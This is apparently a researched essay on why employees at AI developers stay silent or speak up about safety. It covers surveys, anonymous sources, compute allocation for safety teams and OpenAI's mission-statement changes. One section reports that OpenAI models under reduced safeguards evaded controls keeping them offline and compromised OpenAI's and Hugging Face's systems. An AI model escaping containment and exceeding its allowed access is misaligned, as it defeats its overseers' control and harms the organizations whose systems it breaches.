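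People who may be frightened are hard to survey. AIWI lets respondents skip any question, including which company they work for, and promises not to collect metadata. But to keep impostors out, it also asks trivial questions that only an insider could answer and monitors metadata on how people complete the survey. A cautious employee who reads both statements about metadata may well decide not to take part.

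Because employees choose whether to respond, even honest answers could give a very misleading total. Suppose 300 of a company's 1,000 employees are afraid to raise concerns. If 5% of them respond, compared with 15% of everyone else, only 12.5% of respondents will be afraid. If the response rates are reversed, 56% will be. Either is possible here, since people with a grievance have the most reason to seek out a whistleblower organization, but frightened people have the most reason to avoid one. At least one company has been hostile to AIWI, sending it a cease-and-desist letter during a campaign about whistleblowing policies, according to the technology publication The Information.

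*AI Workers Are Staying Silent on Safety in Meetings* (Mousicos, 2026) describes another survey, by the Movchan Agency, in which 82% of AI workers said they had stayed quiet about a concern in an internal meeting because raising it felt professionally risky, and 54% said this had happened more than once. When asked why, 42% mentioned fear of being blacklisted in the industry, and 40% mentioned fear of losing equity, the company shares that employees often earn gradually by staying.

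The 82% is less alarming than it looks. Milliken and colleagues found almost the same figure, 85%, in ordinary industries. Questions about whether something has ever happened also tend to produce high numbers. An employee with a 10% chance of holding something back in any given month has an 81% chance of doing so at least once in 16 months.

The question covered concerns about capability and accuracy as well as safety. Someone who let an exaggerated sales claim pass would count the same as someone who hid a failed safety test, and nearly a quarter of respondents thought their company overstated what its AI could do. "AI workers" is also a much broader group than the staff of frontier developers. Seventy-two percent said they would support a pause in AI capabilities, which may reflect opinion in the industry, or worried people may have been more likely to answer.

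The reasons people gave are more useful than the total. AI researchers have only a handful of comparable employers, whose staff often know each other, and may have most of their wealth in one company's stock, whereas a nurse who falls out with one hospital can usually find work at another and has no shares to lose.

HRreview's *Employees ‘stay silent’ over harmful AI errors at work* reports that three in ten employees did not feel safe reporting harmful or unethical AI behavior. Writer, the AI company behind the research, studied people who use AI at work, so the finding is not evidence about staff at AI developers.

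Companies have also answered surveys. In the Future of Life Institute's *Indicator Survey Responses 01* (2025), OpenAI said it had a public whistleblowing policy, xAI said it had a private one, and the Chinese developer Zhipu AI preferred not to answer. Employees may still be afraid to use a published policy.

### Private interviews

In March 2024, Gladstone AI, a company commissioned by the US State Department, published a report on the national security risks of AI. The company had spoken to more than 200 experts, including employees of OpenAI, Google DeepMind, Meta and Anthropic. *Employees at Top AI Labs Fear Safety Is an Afterthought, Report Says* (Perrigo, 2024) describes one person who thought their lab was lax about safety because it did not want to slow down, and another who worried that their lab could not contain the kind of system it expected to build soon. Gladstone did not name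 the speakers or their employers, so readers cannot tell whether the complaints were about one company or several.

Gladstone's chief executive, Jeremie Harris, said many of these people thought they would probably lose their influence over later decisions if they went public. That loss matters most to people who care most about the mission, but it doesn't discourage them from raising concerns internally. Some may keep quiet in public so that they can keep arguing inside the company. The interviews are also more than two years old, and the companies have changed a great deal since.

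*Call on AI companies publish your whistleblowing policies*, a post from AIWI's July 2025 campaign, draws on interviews with current and former insiders. It says that many employees did not know, understand or trust their company's reporting system. One knew little about the procedures and said that "it feels uncomfortable to inquire about them directly". Another expected a report to bring "subtle, indirect consequences rather than overt retaliation like termination".

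AIWI was campaigning at the time, and "many" could mean ten people or a hundred. Still, the second comment fits Burris's finding that managers give lower ratings to employees who challenge existing practices. This employee would have a reason to keep quiet even if the company had never dismissed anyone for raising a concern.

AIWI has also reviewed six cases in which the whistleblower's identity is public. In all six, the whistleblower tried internal channels before going outside, and the company made some kind of change. This is encouraging, but the sample leaves out people who had no need to become whistleblowers because their managers fixed the problem, and people who gave up after one attempt and never became known.

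### Haste and the Hugging Face incident

In July 2026, OpenAI models running with reduced safeguards in internal cybersecurity tests got around controls meant to keep them off the internet and compromised some of OpenAI's research systems and those of Hugging Face. OpenAI's *The Hugging Face incident and the road ahead* (2026) attributes the incident mainly to a very capable, unreleased research model.

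WIRED reported that OpenAI staff blamed haste for the incident, and that Boaz Barak, a researcher at the company, called for a change in its culture. According to Axios' *OpenAI saw warning signs weeks before Hugging Face breach* (2026), OpenAI conceded that, "with the benefit of hindsight", some early signals could have led to a faster response.

Silence is only one possible reason for a missed signal. Nobody may have understood it at the time, or someone may have spoken up and been overruled, as happened to the two employees who had e-mailed executives months earlier about poor monitoring during tests. Their warning is evidence that speaking up had little effect. Haste could explain any of these possibilities, because a hurried team has less time to look at odd results and its members may feel that a question would hold everyone up.

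### What staff tell one another

In September 2026, the Anthropic researcher Jacob Coxon resigned and publicly criticized the company's approach to safety. The Irish Times' *'Gambling with our lives'* (2026) reports that one employee wrote in a group chat, "It's what we've all been saying", and that another wrote approvingly that Coxon had taken the group chat public.

The article draws on a dozen employees across several companies, who described staff at Anthropic, OpenAI, Meta and Google discussing the risks in office messaging channels, encrypted chats and private dinners. Nine said that employees at OpenAI, Anthropic and Google DeepMind had gathered to discuss what to do after the Hugging Face incident. Six said that some workers were urging top executives to pause development until there were proper safeguards. Some concerns were therefore reaching executives, although the use of encrypted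 chats suggests that other employees preferred their employer not to read what they wrote.

Two months later, *AI employees sound alarm* (Mills, 2026), published on the news site Axios, reported that many Anthropic and OpenAI employees no longer believed their companies' most powerful unreleased models could be released safely. The article cited more than two dozen sources familiar with the internal debates. Some thought the problem could be solved, while others wanted the companies to stop training new models. Researchers and employees who knew about the models feared that executives would choose profits over safety, and several employees felt that executives no longer understood how serious the risks were.

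An OpenAI spokesperson replied that the company had adopted new safety requirements that could slow its releases. Anthropic's spokesperson said that keeping a model internal does not make it safe and that the company might hold back even to its own disadvantage. The spokesperson also said Anthropic had delayed part of a recent model's training to allow for more security. If so, Anthropic has already accepted some delay for safety, though delaying training is a much smaller sacrifice than giving up a finished product.

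Senior people at AI companies had already voiced many of these employees' fears in public. Anthropic's alignment lead had written on X in September that development was quickly becoming too fast to keep safe, and OpenAI's chief executive, Sam Altman, had praised his chief scientist's proposal for industry-wide limits. Staff could apparently say that AI was dangerous, but the anonymous sources also criticized their own executives' judgment and motives. Many of the employees Milliken and colleagues interviewed avoided criticizing a boss or colleague, so it is not surprising that these sources spoke to a reporter only if she withheld their names.

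### What anonymous sources can show

A reporter can check where a source works and compare that person's account with others. When two dozen people describe the same argument, it almost certainly took place. But readers can infer very little from the number of sources about how many of their colleagues agree with them. If the two companies employed 10,000 people between them and only 1% thought the newest models were too dangerous to release, there would still be 100 potential sources.

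The sources may not be independent either. People in the same group chat read the same messages and can come to believe that everyone agrees with them. Some may also have spoken to more than one reporter, so adding the dozen people in The Irish Times to the two dozen in Axios could count them twice. Employees who think their company is handling the risks well have less reason to contact a journalist.

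People who speak anonymously are not necessarily afraid of retaliation. Most companies forbid staff to discuss unreleased products with the press, so even an employee who doesn't fear her manager would want to hide her name. Researchers also speak privately when they aren't accusing anyone. Qureshi describes a writer's off-the-record interviews with researchers at frontier laboratories. Almost none of them knew what career advice to give an ordinary 17-year-old. They expected mass job losses and found the time scary, but they continued to build AI.

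Anonymous accounts in news articles often omit whether the source first told anyone inside the company, which is the most important detail for understanding organizational silence. Without it, readers can't distinguish an employee who complained to her manager before going to a reporter from one who went straight to the reporter and may be silent at work.

### Researchers who argue in the open

Some employees speak up under their own names. *Inside the AI industry's grassroots rebellion* (Curi, 2026) describes a small group of elite researchers who openly clash with their companies' strategy. Very few people can do their work, and in 2025 competition for them pushed some pay packages into the hundreds of millions of dollars. They often have favorable terms for receiving their equity and wide freedom to post on X. A company that punished one of them could lose the researcher to a rival within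 days and might alarm the others.

Employees also seem to influence company decisions. Some told Curi that they had helped move OpenAI from resisting regulation toward working with state lawmakers, and the company backed a transparency bill in Illinois and an auditing bill in California. Its president, Greg Brockman, dropped plans to give another $25 million to a political group that some researchers had criticized. At Anthropic, researchers complicated the company's efforts to reach a deal with the Pentagon, and several of Coxon's colleagues endorsed his concerns while still working there. Employees of several companies have also signed joint letters.

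The researchers may be claiming too much credit. OpenAI's spokesperson welcomed the internal debate but said the company based its policies on what it saw in its own technology. People close to the companies said executives had also adapted to a political backlash and to closer scrutiny after safety incidents. But a source close to the Trump administration complained that the researchers had "neutered" OpenAI. That complaint is better evidence of the researchers' influence than their own accounts, because the source disliked that influence.

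This makes it hard to describe frontier AI developers as uniformly silent. In most industries, scientists who publicly attacked their company's political strategy could not expect to keep their jobs. But Curi's clearest examples concern laws, donations and government contracts, which a researcher can argue about without accusing a teammate or delaying a colleague's launch. Since voice and silence are largely independent, the same researchers could be outspoken about regulation and quiet about a friend's careless test. OpenAI's dismissal of three safety researchers in October 2026 also reminded staff that open dissent has limits.

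### Staff without bargaining power

Curi's account is about star employees, and there is hardly any evidence about the other people who work at these companies. The rule for when to speak suggests how much their position could matter. All four employees in the table see the same fault and care about it equally. As before, the numbers are invented.

| Employee | p | B | q | C | p × B | q × C | Result |
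|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Sought-after researcher | 0.3 | 150 | 0.05 | 60 | 45 | 3 | speaks |
| Experienced engineer | 0.1 | 150 | 0.2 | 60 | 15 | 12 | speaks |
| The same engineer on a work visa | 0.1 | 150 | 0.2 | 100 | 15 | 20 | silent |
| Junior researcher | 0.05 | 150 | 0.2 | 60 | 7.5 | 12 | silent |

An engineer on a visa may have more to lose by speaking up than an equally bold colleague, because if she loses her job and cannot find another sponsor in time, she may have to leave the country. A junior researcher has less to gain from speaking up because senior people are less likely to listen to him. Operations staff may also be in a weak position to speak up. They see when someone shortens a test or moves a deadline, but they rarely publish work that would make rival companies compete to hire them.

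A junior employee could ask a famous colleague to raise the problem for her, if she knows one well enough. But having famous, outspoken colleagues might also make her less likely to act, if she assumes that people so senior and well informed have noticed the problem too (the voice bystander effect).

Contract workers probably have the least power. *Ghost Workers in the AI Machine*, a report by the union AWU-CWA and the advocacy group TechEquity on US data workers who help train AI, describes low wages, unpaid training time, unclear evaluation metrics and loss of access to work. A union has an interest in finding such problems, but these conditions would make it very hard to speak up safely. A worker who complains about unsafe outputs and then stops receiving tasks may never learn whether the complaint was the reason.

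## How safety teams compete for leadership attention and computing power

A safety researcher can feel free to speak, get a fair hearing and still not get what she asked for. Her team competes with others for computing power, engineers and time for testing before a launch. The team must repeatedly persuade senior leaders, whose answers influence whether its members keep asking.

### Selling an issue

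Organizational researchers use the term "issue selling" for the efforts of people below the top to win senior leaders' attention and resources for a problem. Jane Dutton and Susan Ashford set out the theory in 1993. Leaders can attend to only a few of the problems in a large organization, so they may neglect a serious problem in favor of a minor one with a better advocate. The seller has to decide whether to raise the issue, how to present it, whom to enlist and which channel to use.

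Suppose a researcher wants 500 chips for a month to test whether a model hides its abilities. She could present the test as a duty to the public or as a way to avoid withdrawing a product later. She could ask alone or with the head of security, and she could submit a formal request or catch the chief scientist after a meeting. Choosing well among these options raises p, the chance that speaking changes the decision. An ally may also lower q, the chance of a penalty, because two people are harder to dismiss as troublemakers.

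In *Moves that matter* (2001), Dutton, Ashford and colleagues analyzed 82 accounts of issue selling from 42 midlevel managers at a nonprofit hospital, according to MIT Sloan Management Review's *Issue Selling in the Organization*. The managers emphasized packaging, timing and involving other people. Their accounts are evidence of what managers believe works, and a manager may credit her timing for a proposal's success when her boss had already decided to approve it.

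People raising an issue also judge their audience before they choose their arguments. In *Reading the wind*, Dutton, Ashford and colleagues (1997) asked middle managers what makes a good context for raising an issue. The managers most often mentioned top managers' willingness to listen and a supportive culture.

### What makes people willing to take the risk

Some issues can damage the seller's image even if she succeeds. *Out on a Limb* (Ashford, Rothbard and colleagues, 1998) examined one such issue, surveying more than 1,000 female managers about their willingness to raise gender equity at work. Women were more willing when they felt supported by the organization and had a warm, trusting relationship with the decision-makers. Both made success seem more likely and harm to their image less likely. Women were also more willing where raising issues was normal, because it seemed less risky.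 Differences between individuals did not predict willingness.

If the same is true of safety researchers, a company would gain more by giving them good access to its leaders than by hiring unusually brave people. But the survey measured willingness to raise an issue, and people often do less than they say they would. An experiment in *Red Light, Green Light* supports the emphasis on context. An exclusive culture affected female managers' willingness to raise gender equity more than any other cue the researchers varied.

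A researcher who asks for more compute for her own team has a similar image problem, since colleagues may suspect her of trying to expand her own influence. Nancy Rothbard told Knowledge at Wharton, a business school publication, that women in human resources were more willing to raise gender equity because they felt it was part of their role. A safety researcher's role may similarly give her more standing to object than a product engineer with the same worry. But leaders may discount her objection because they expect safety staff to object.

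### Moral and economic arguments

*The money or the morals?* (Mayer, Ashford and colleagues, 2019) found that moral arguments were more effective than economic ones at persuading managers to act on social issues such as protecting the environment or curbing poverty, especially when employees linked the moral arguments to the organization's values or mission. They seemed to work by making managers expect to feel guilty if they refused, rather than by inspiring them. Employees tend to believe that economic arguments work best, even for social issues.

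The American Psychological Association's press release, *Advocating for social issues at work more likely to succeed linking morality* (2019), describes the four studies. Three were surveys, one of 141 working adults and two of employee-manager pairs (88 and 305 pairs). Managers devoted more time, money and attention to an issue when the employee used moral language that fit the company's mission. Moral language without that link was less effective, and Mayer warned that it might backfire by showing how little the issue had to do with the company's main work.

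In the fourth study, an experiment, the economic argument did better. The researchers asked 170 adults to imagine that they were supervisors at a manufacturing company and that an employee had suggested a green technology. Mayer reasonably thought the participants might have answered according to how they believed managers should decide. But in the surveys, employees chose their own arguments, and they may have saved moral ones for managers who already sympathized. The advantage of moral language is still uncertain, because the surveys are more realistic but the experiment isolates cause better.

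At an AI developer whose mission includes safety, a researcher can easily link her request to the mission, and so can a product manager if the mission also includes giving people access to useful AI. A leader who thinks an early launch serves the mission is unlikely to feel guilty about refusing to delay it.

The choice of argument can also protect the speaker. In an experiment by Tim Kundro and Rothbard, participants worked with a fictitious teammate who refused to continue because looking up ideas online could lead to plagiarism. The teammate either called this a serious moral issue or explained that it could hurt the platform and its workers. Participants were less likely to scold or disparage a teammate who gave the second explanation. Powerful men, however, did not face more retaliation when they made the moral objection. A junior researcher would therefore be unwise to object the way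 a powerful male colleague does.

### How responsible-AI staff get things done

The closest evidence about AI comes from people who work on fairness, privacy and similar concerns at technology companies. In *Walking the Walk of AI Ethics*, Ali, Christin and colleagues (2023) interviewed 25 people, mostly current or former members of responsible-AI teams. Coworkers were usually friendly and willing to help in principle, but few responsible-AI staff could require product changes. Ali and colleagues call these staff ethics entrepreneurs because they had to win support person by person.

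Safety teams competed mainly with launch dates for attention. Product teams often asked for an ethics review after they had trained a model, when any serious criticism would delay its release. One former employee remembered people telling her, "We don't have time for this, we have to get to launch." Ethics staff had better experiences when product teams consulted them at the design stage, when no one had much to lose by listening. The hospital managers also thought that timing mattered.

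Performance targets were another obstacle. One interviewee was advised early on that everything would change if the chief executive made ethics or fairness one of the company's main metrics. Another, an intern at a company that earned money from user engagement, had to look for proof that the company would lose more by leaving its platform alone than by slowing it down, and he never saw any while he was there. Engineers who received fairness tools asked what score they needed, perhaps 80% or 85%, and often nobody could tell them.

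Several people responded by presenting ethics as a matter of product quality. One said she very rarely used words like "fairness" or "ethics" and told product teams she was there to help them make something better. This is close to moral muteness, the avoidance of moral language by people who hold moral views. It also differs from the approach supported by Mayer and colleagues' surveys, perhaps because a product team's daily goals have less to do with the company's values than the company's public statements do. However, the tactic gives a team no reason to cancel a product that works well but does harm.

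In 75 interviews for *Epistemic Power in AI Ethics Labor*, Widder (2024) found a similar preference for technical language. AI ethics work gained some legitimacy when it drew its authority from automation and numbers. This may help safety teams at frontier developers, since much of their work is measuring models. But a researcher with a worry she can't yet measure will have trouble getting the compute to measure it, much as NASA's engineers had to show that the damage was serious before they could get pictures of it.

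How much a request threatens the company's plans also matters. Widder, Zhen and colleagues (2023), in *It's about power*, surveyed 115 software practitioners about their own ethical concerns and interviewed 21 of them. They sorted the concerns by how much of the organization's purpose each one challenged:

- A bug. An engineer found an error in safety software for construction cranes, and the company investigated enthusiastically.
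- A feature. An engineer suggested making a virtual-reality product usable with one hand, as a competitor had. She heard that nobody had asked for it.
- A whole product. A contractor had to help a client find customers likely to take on unsustainable debt. No change to the software would have resolved his concern.
- The company itself. An employee at a payday lender thought the business was wrong and said, "It's not really a concern you can raise."

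Concerns that challenged entrenched goals were harder to resolve. An AI safety team may therefore find it easier to get a flaw in a model fixed than to get the company to reconsider whether to train the model. Counting only the fixes would then overstate the team's influence.

Neither study can show how common these experiences are. Widder and colleagues recruited people who already had concerns. Ali and colleagues contacted more than 150 people to get 25 interviews, and many declined because of non-disclosure agreements or other worries about confidentiality. The companies they studied were also large technology and consulting firms, each with about 6,000 employees or more. A frontier developer with a safety mission may give its safety team more authority than these firms do.

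IT Brew's *What to do when faced with a moral dilemma as a developer* (2026) reports that over half of 421 software developers surveyed had regretted the social impact of a project at their current company. Their regret does not show whether they objected at the time.

### The risk to the seller

When a company has no formal process for stopping a product, an individual has to do it. One man who had started his company's AI ethics work told Ali and colleagues that he left because he expected to be the one who found a problem near a launch and had to act as the whistleblower, without any protection. He thought the people who had to deliver such news were often too junior for that kind of decision.

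If managers judge a product team by whether it launches on time, its members are worse off whenever the ethics specialist succeeds. She needs their goodwill for the next review, so she may let small problems pass even if no manager has threatened anyone. Interviewees also thought that people from marginalized backgrounds, who often cared most about the work, faced more of this pressure. Several mentioned Timnit Gebru, a Black computer scientist whose departure from Google made headlines in 2020.

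A few interviewees worked at companies that required an impact assessment early in a project and sent sensitive uses to a committee for approval. They mostly liked this system. A researcher who triggers a compulsory review is following a procedure, so colleagues have less reason to resent her.

### OpenAI's promise of 20%

In July 2023 OpenAI created the Superalignment team, led by its chief scientist Ilya Sutskever and the researcher Jan Leike, to find ways of controlling AI systems much smarter than people. The company tried to settle the team's share in advance by saying it would dedicate 20% of the compute it had "secured to date" to the problem over the next four years.

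A reserved share should reduce the need for issue selling, because the team can run an uncertain experiment without persuading anyone that it will succeed. But the wording allowed very different amounts. Suppose OpenAI had 100 units of compute in the first year and its total doubled every year. The table shows what the team would receive under three readings.

| Year | Company's total | 20% of the current total | 20 units every year | 20 units spread over four years |
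|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 100 | 20 | 20 | 5 |
| 2 | 200 | 40 | 20 | 5 |
| 3 | 400 | 80 | 20 | 5 |
| 4 | 800 | 160 | 20 | 5 |

In July 2023, OpenAI pledged 20% of the compute it had "secured to date" to work on aligning superintelligence over four years. That wording excludes compute acquired later, though people who remember the promise as "20% of OpenAI's compute" may have expected 20% of the current total each year. The difference could be large. Spread evenly, the pledge comes to 5% of the 2023 compute a year. If OpenAI's total doubled annually, 20% of the total in the fourth year would be 32 times that amount.

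Fortune reported in May 2024, citing about half a dozen people familiar with the team, that OpenAI's leaders had repeatedly turned down the team's requests for chips and that the team's compute never came close to 20%. If their account is right, the team had to argue for each request despite the promise. OpenAI may still not have broken the promise, because under the least generous reading the team was due only 5% in its first year.

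Sutskever and Leike both left that month. Leike wrote on X that he had disagreed with OpenAI's leaders about priorities for quite some time. He said his team had been "sailing against the wind" and had sometimes struggled for compute, and that safety had taken second place to "shiny products". OpenAI's chief executive, Sam Altman, agreed that the company had a lot more to do and said it was committed to doing it. Altman and OpenAI's president, Greg Brockman, then defended the company's safety record in a longer statement. Neither reply included how much compute the team had received. OpenAI dissolved the team less than a year into the four-year promise and moved its work into other research groups.

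Leike knew what his team had asked for, so his account deserves substantial weight, but he was leaving after a long dispute. Fortune's sources may have been his close colleagues, so the two accounts may not be fully independent. Comparing the team's requests for computing power and its allocations with those of other teams would settle much of the argument, but these records are not public.

Leike said he had spoken up for a long time and got too little in return. Psychological safety would not have solved that problem. The researchers who remained had seen that even a team with a famous leader and a public promise could struggle to get resources, which gave them a reason to lower their estimates of p.

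### Teams that move or disappear

Reorganizations can weaken a safety team even when nobody cuts its budget. An intern in Ali and colleagues' study had three bosses in three months and could not find out which projects people had already tried. Staff who work through personal relationships have to rebuild them after each reorganization. The survey of female managers suggests that trust in decision-makers affects whether people raise a risky issue.

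In February 2026 OpenAI disbanded its Mission Alignment team, a small group that promoted the company's mission to staff and the public. Its leader, Josh Achiam, became chief futurist and has since left the company. The decision mattered more for leaders' attention than for computing power, because the team was not a large research group competing for it.

The Preparedness team, which assessed whether models posed catastrophic risks and designed ways to contain them, is a more disputed case. In August 2026 the Financial Times reported that OpenAI had disbanded it at the end of July, a few weeks after the attack on Hugging Face. TNW repeated the claim in *OpenAI split up the team that assessed catastrophic model risks* (2026) without asking OpenAI for comment, as it later admitted. An OpenAI spokesperson then told TNW, "We have not disbanded the Preparedness team," and said that the research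 leaders for cybersecurity, biological and chemical risks, and AI self-improvement all reported to Saachi Jain, the head of safety.

The Financial Times reported that OpenAI had assigned areas such as biology and cybersecurity to senior staff in existing teams, and according to TNW nobody disputes this. Nobody seems to have lost a job. The two accounts still differ on whether people in several teams who report to one head of safety are a Preparedness team.

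There is a good argument for placing safety specialists in product and research groups instead of a central team. They see a model earlier, when it is easier to change, and a central team can end up filing warnings without acting on them. But these specialists may depend on people who want to launch on time. A specialist whose warning about biology is rejected by her group's leader also has fewer colleagues who can tell her that cybersecurity staff have noticed something similar. Where she sits matters less than whether the head of safety can overrule the group's leader.

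The personnel changes are clearer than the structural ones. OpenAI's previous head of safety, Johannes Heidecke, left in July. Dylan Scandinaro, who had run Preparedness since February, moved to work on AI systems that improve themselves. Any researcher who had spent the spring earning both men's trust had to start again. In August OpenAI limited internal work with Astra, which shows that it could still restrain itself, but TNW notes that the company did not say who made that decision.

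### How safety work gains resources

Safety teams sometimes win this competition. In August 2026, Anthropic reassigned engineers to safety work, a bigger commitment than a statement of support because those engineers could have been building products. That month, OpenAI also accepted the extra computing power needed to monitor its models' use of tools.

OpenAI made that change after the attack on Hugging Face. The two employees who e-mailed executives about poor monitoring had made much the same point months earlier, when leaders could still regard the problem as hypothetical. A safety team can keep a costed proposal ready for the next time an incident gets leaders' attention. But relying on incidents to secure funding is a poor way to prepare for a disaster that may happen without a smaller one first.

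### When a refusal is suppression

Leaders may refuse a request for compute because they think another use is more valuable. But if they refuse because they want to avoid an unwelcome result or discourage people from asking, they are suppressing a concern rather than rationing compute. The refusal can look the same in either case, particularly to the person who receives it.

The number of times a safety team is refused compute means little unless it is compared with how other teams fared. If a company's teams ask for 300 units of compute and only 100 exist, the average team will get a third of what it requests. A safety team that asks for 90 units and gets 30 has done as well as the average. If it gets only 10, or 11% of its request, the other teams can share the remaining 90, or 43% of the 210 they asked for. That would show that leaders gave safety a low priority, but not that they feared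 what the team might find.

Better evidence of suppression would be that a leader cut a project's compute just after it produced a bad result, refused a test that required almost no resources, or penalized someone for asking. By this standard, the public evidence about Superalignment supports the claim that OpenAI's leaders gave it low priority and perhaps broke a promise, but it doesn't show that they wanted to prevent particular findings.

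Ordinary rationing can still serve the public badly. Suppose a unit of compute would earn a company 10 if used for a product, but would save the company 4 and outsiders another 20 if used for safety research. Unless the product brings outsiders a comparable benefit, they would want the company to choose safety. A mission is supposed to make the company's leaders count the benefit to outsiders as well. If they count only the company's own gains, they will choose the product, and they can do so without hiding anything or resenting anyone.

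Refusals also affect later requests. Suppose a safety team makes 20 requests in a year, each for the same amount of compute, and leaders approve 5. The next year the team requests only the 5 it expects to get, and leaders approve them all. The approval rate has risen from 25% to 100%, but the team has no more compute than before, and leaders no longer hear about the other 15 experiments. To learn about them, leaders would have to ask the researchers what they have stopped requesting.

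## Mission language, product language and moral silence

The habit of avoiding words like "ethics" at work, which Ali and colleagues found among responsible-AI staff, is much older than AI. In *The Moral Muteness of Managers*, Bird and Waters (1989) described how many managers are reluctant to discuss moral issues in moral terms. A morally mute manager may still speak up. He might object to a supplier because it employs children, for example, but tell colleagues that the supplier is a risk to the brand.

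### Why managers avoid moral words

Bird and Waters found that many business people saw moral talk as a threat to three things:

- Harmony. Calling a decision wrong implies that a colleague has done something wrong.
- Efficiency. People can settle an argument about price by splitting the difference, but an argument about right and wrong may go on for weeks.
- Their own image of power and effectiveness. A manager who appeals to ethics may look too soft for hard decisions.

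Bird and Waters also write that, over time, moral silence causes stress for individual managers, leaves abuses unaddressed, and weakens the authority of ethical standards. Managers can also develop what Bird and Waters call moral amnesia about their work. A manager who always calls child labor a brand risk may eventually think of it only that way, and will then have no objection to a supplier that hides it well.

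Bird, Westley and Waters (1989), in *The uses of moral talk*, analyzed interviews with managers and found seven uses for moral language, some of them contradictory. Whether managers use moral language is therefore weak evidence of whether they have moral concerns. Interviews cannot fully solve this problem, because managers may later give the interviewer a nobler reason for a purely commercial decision.

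### How the moral side of a decision fades

Moral amnesia is close to ethical fading, in which people deceive themselves and lose sight of the moral side of a decision. *Ethical Fading* (Tenbrunsel and Messick, 2004) identifies four things that make this easier.

The first is euphemism. Ethics Unwrapped's *Ethical Fading* gives the example of people who say they did not bribe anyone but just "greased the wheels". At an AI developer, "shipping with known limitations" could describe a harmless quirk or a serious danger.

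Gradual change also hides the moral side of a decision, because people compare each step with the last one. Suppose a company tests a model for 60 days before release and then cuts the time by 10% for each new model. After ten cuts, only 21 days are left. An engineer who would have protested against a sudden 65% cut has never seen one larger than 10%. Welsh, Ordóñez and colleagues, in *The slippery slope*, found that small transgressions make larger ones more likely.

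People also misjudge causes. A developer might blame a harm entirely on the person who misused the model and overlook the decision to release it. Finally, people's self-image affects how they see events, so someone who thinks of herself as careful may not notice when she is careless.

Ethical fading does not count as silence under the usual definition, because the person has no concern to withhold. She could truthfully say in a survey that she feels safe to speak and never holds anything back, and she would have nothing to report to a hotline. Tenbrunsel and Messick argue that ethics training has limited effect if it ignores self-deception. The team may need an outsider to raise the ethical question that its members no longer notice.

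### What reminders of money do

In *Seeing green*, Kouchaki, Smith-Crowe and colleagues (2013) tested whether thinking about business can produce this effect. They ran four studies in which some participants saw subtle reminders of money, such as money-related words or a picture of currency.

In the first study, participants who had seen the reminders were more likely than a control group to say they would do something unethical. In the second, they were more likely to adopt a "business decision frame". Smith-Crowe told Time that people in this frame weigh costs and benefits and leave out other things, such as moral issues. The last two studies linked the frame to the unethical outcomes. These findings could help explain why the economic argument did better in Mayer and colleagues' experiment.

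Kathleen Vohs, who had done similar research, told Time that small reminders of money could lead people to lie and cheat ten minutes later. Large effects from such weak cues deserve some suspicion, and other researchers have had trouble reproducing several money-reminder results. The studies are therefore modest evidence that a business frame can lead people to neglect moral questions. They are even weaker evidence about people who work with revenue targets for years, since those people have much stronger exposure but also have time to notice it and argue about it.

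### Why people who discuss catastrophe may still be silent

Moral muteness seems a poor description of frontier AI developers, whose executives and researchers talk publicly about mass unemployment and human extinction. When staff at these companies keep quiet, a lack of moral vocabulary cannot be the only reason.

General talk about catastrophe avoids all three threats that Bird and Waters describe. Someone who says "AI could be disastrous for humanity" doesn't accuse a colleague or delay a launch, and can make their own work sound more important. Someone who says "We should not release this model on Thursday" implies that the people who approved the release were wrong, holds up the work and may look difficult. Staff could therefore talk about catastrophe every day without ever objecting to a particular release.

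Two features of these companies might make the second sentence even harder. One is product language, which can turn a moral objection into a scheduling question. The table gives invented examples.

| What a researcher believes | How it reaches the launch meeting | What would settle it there |
|---|---|---|
| We do not know whether this model is safe | Testing needs two more weeks | A new date |
| Some users will come to harm | The filter fails 3% of the time | A lower failure rate |
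| We should not build this | No agenda item fits | Nothing |

Translating a moral concern into product language is often useful. A team that is told a filter's measured failure rate will assign an engineer and set a deadline, but it may do neither if it is only urged to be responsible. Translation works badly for the last objection, because the meeting is for deciding when and how to launch, not whether to.

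Some evidence suggests that this happens. According to Fortune (2024), OpenAI gave its staff nine days to test the safety of its GPT-4o model before launch. People who think nine days is too short can argue for twelve without anyone having to ask what result would make the company cancel. The executives who received the e-mailed warning about poor monitoring also replied in terms of the release schedule, which fits Leike's complaint that products had come first. But their e-mail was short, and they may have discussed the dangers elsewhere.

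The mission itself may also make the moral question seem settled. If the company exists to benefit humanity, an employee who wants to delay its work can seem to oppose that benefit. Many employees at Amnesty believed that managers used the mission this way to dismiss complaints.

Adding a mission to the earlier launch example shows how this could happen. A delay loses 1 unit of value, and launching without it carries a 5% chance of a 50-unit harm. The expected harm is 2.5, so delay is the better choice. Now suppose a leader values the mission's success at 10,000 and thinks the delay would reduce its chances by 0.1 percentage points, perhaps because people would wait longer for new medicines. She now expects the delay to lose 11, so she decides to launch. A researcher who values the mission just as highly might think that the harm, if it occurred, would also cut the mission's chances by 10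 percentage points. That adds 50 to the expected harm (5% × 10% × 10,000), bringing it to 52.5, so he wants the delay.

Both of them care about humanity, but they disagree about a fact that appealing to the mission cannot settle. Problems arise if the leader takes his estimate as a sign of weak commitment. Her case against a delay is stronger if she believes that waiting would help less careful competitors.

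If product language is the problem, moral words should become rarer as a launch approaches, whereas if the mission is the problem, people should keep using them, mostly to argue for going ahead. Meeting transcripts like those from NASA would help to distinguish the two explanations, but no AI developer seems to have published any. The public evidence is mainly official texts and a few leaked messages.

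### OpenAI's changing mission statement

OpenAI's nonprofit has to describe its mission or main activities in a yearly tax return. The description has legal weight because the US tax authority can use it to judge whether a charity is keeping to its purpose (Willison, 2026, *The evolution of OpenAI's mission statement*). The table compares the wording on safety and money, using the list in *OpenAI changed its mission statement 6 times in 9 years* (Gioino, 2026).

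| Tax year | Safety | Money |
|---|---|---|
| 2016–2020 | "help the world build safe AI technology" | "unconstrained by a need to generate financial return" |
| 2021 | "develop and responsibly deploy safe AI technology" | the same |
| 2022–2023 | the same, plus AI that "safely benefits humanity" | the same |
| 2024 | none | none |

The early versions of the mission statement also mentioned a wish to share plans and capabilities openly, but OpenAI's *Form 990* for 2020 no longer included this. The mission still took up two long sentences in the form for 2023. In the form for 2024, OpenAI reduced it to one, which commits the organization to ensuring "that artificial general intelligence benefits all of humanity".

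Alnoor Ebrahim, a professor of management at Tufts University, was the first to notice that OpenAI had dropped the word "safely". He connects the change with OpenAI becoming a business increasingly focused on profits, and Gioino quotes his view that it now puts profits ahead of safety. Gioino adds that every earlier return contained "safely", but her own list shows that word, the one in the headlines, only in 2022 and 2023. All the earlier versions mentioned "safe" AI, so OpenAI removed safety wording that had appeared in its returns for eight years.

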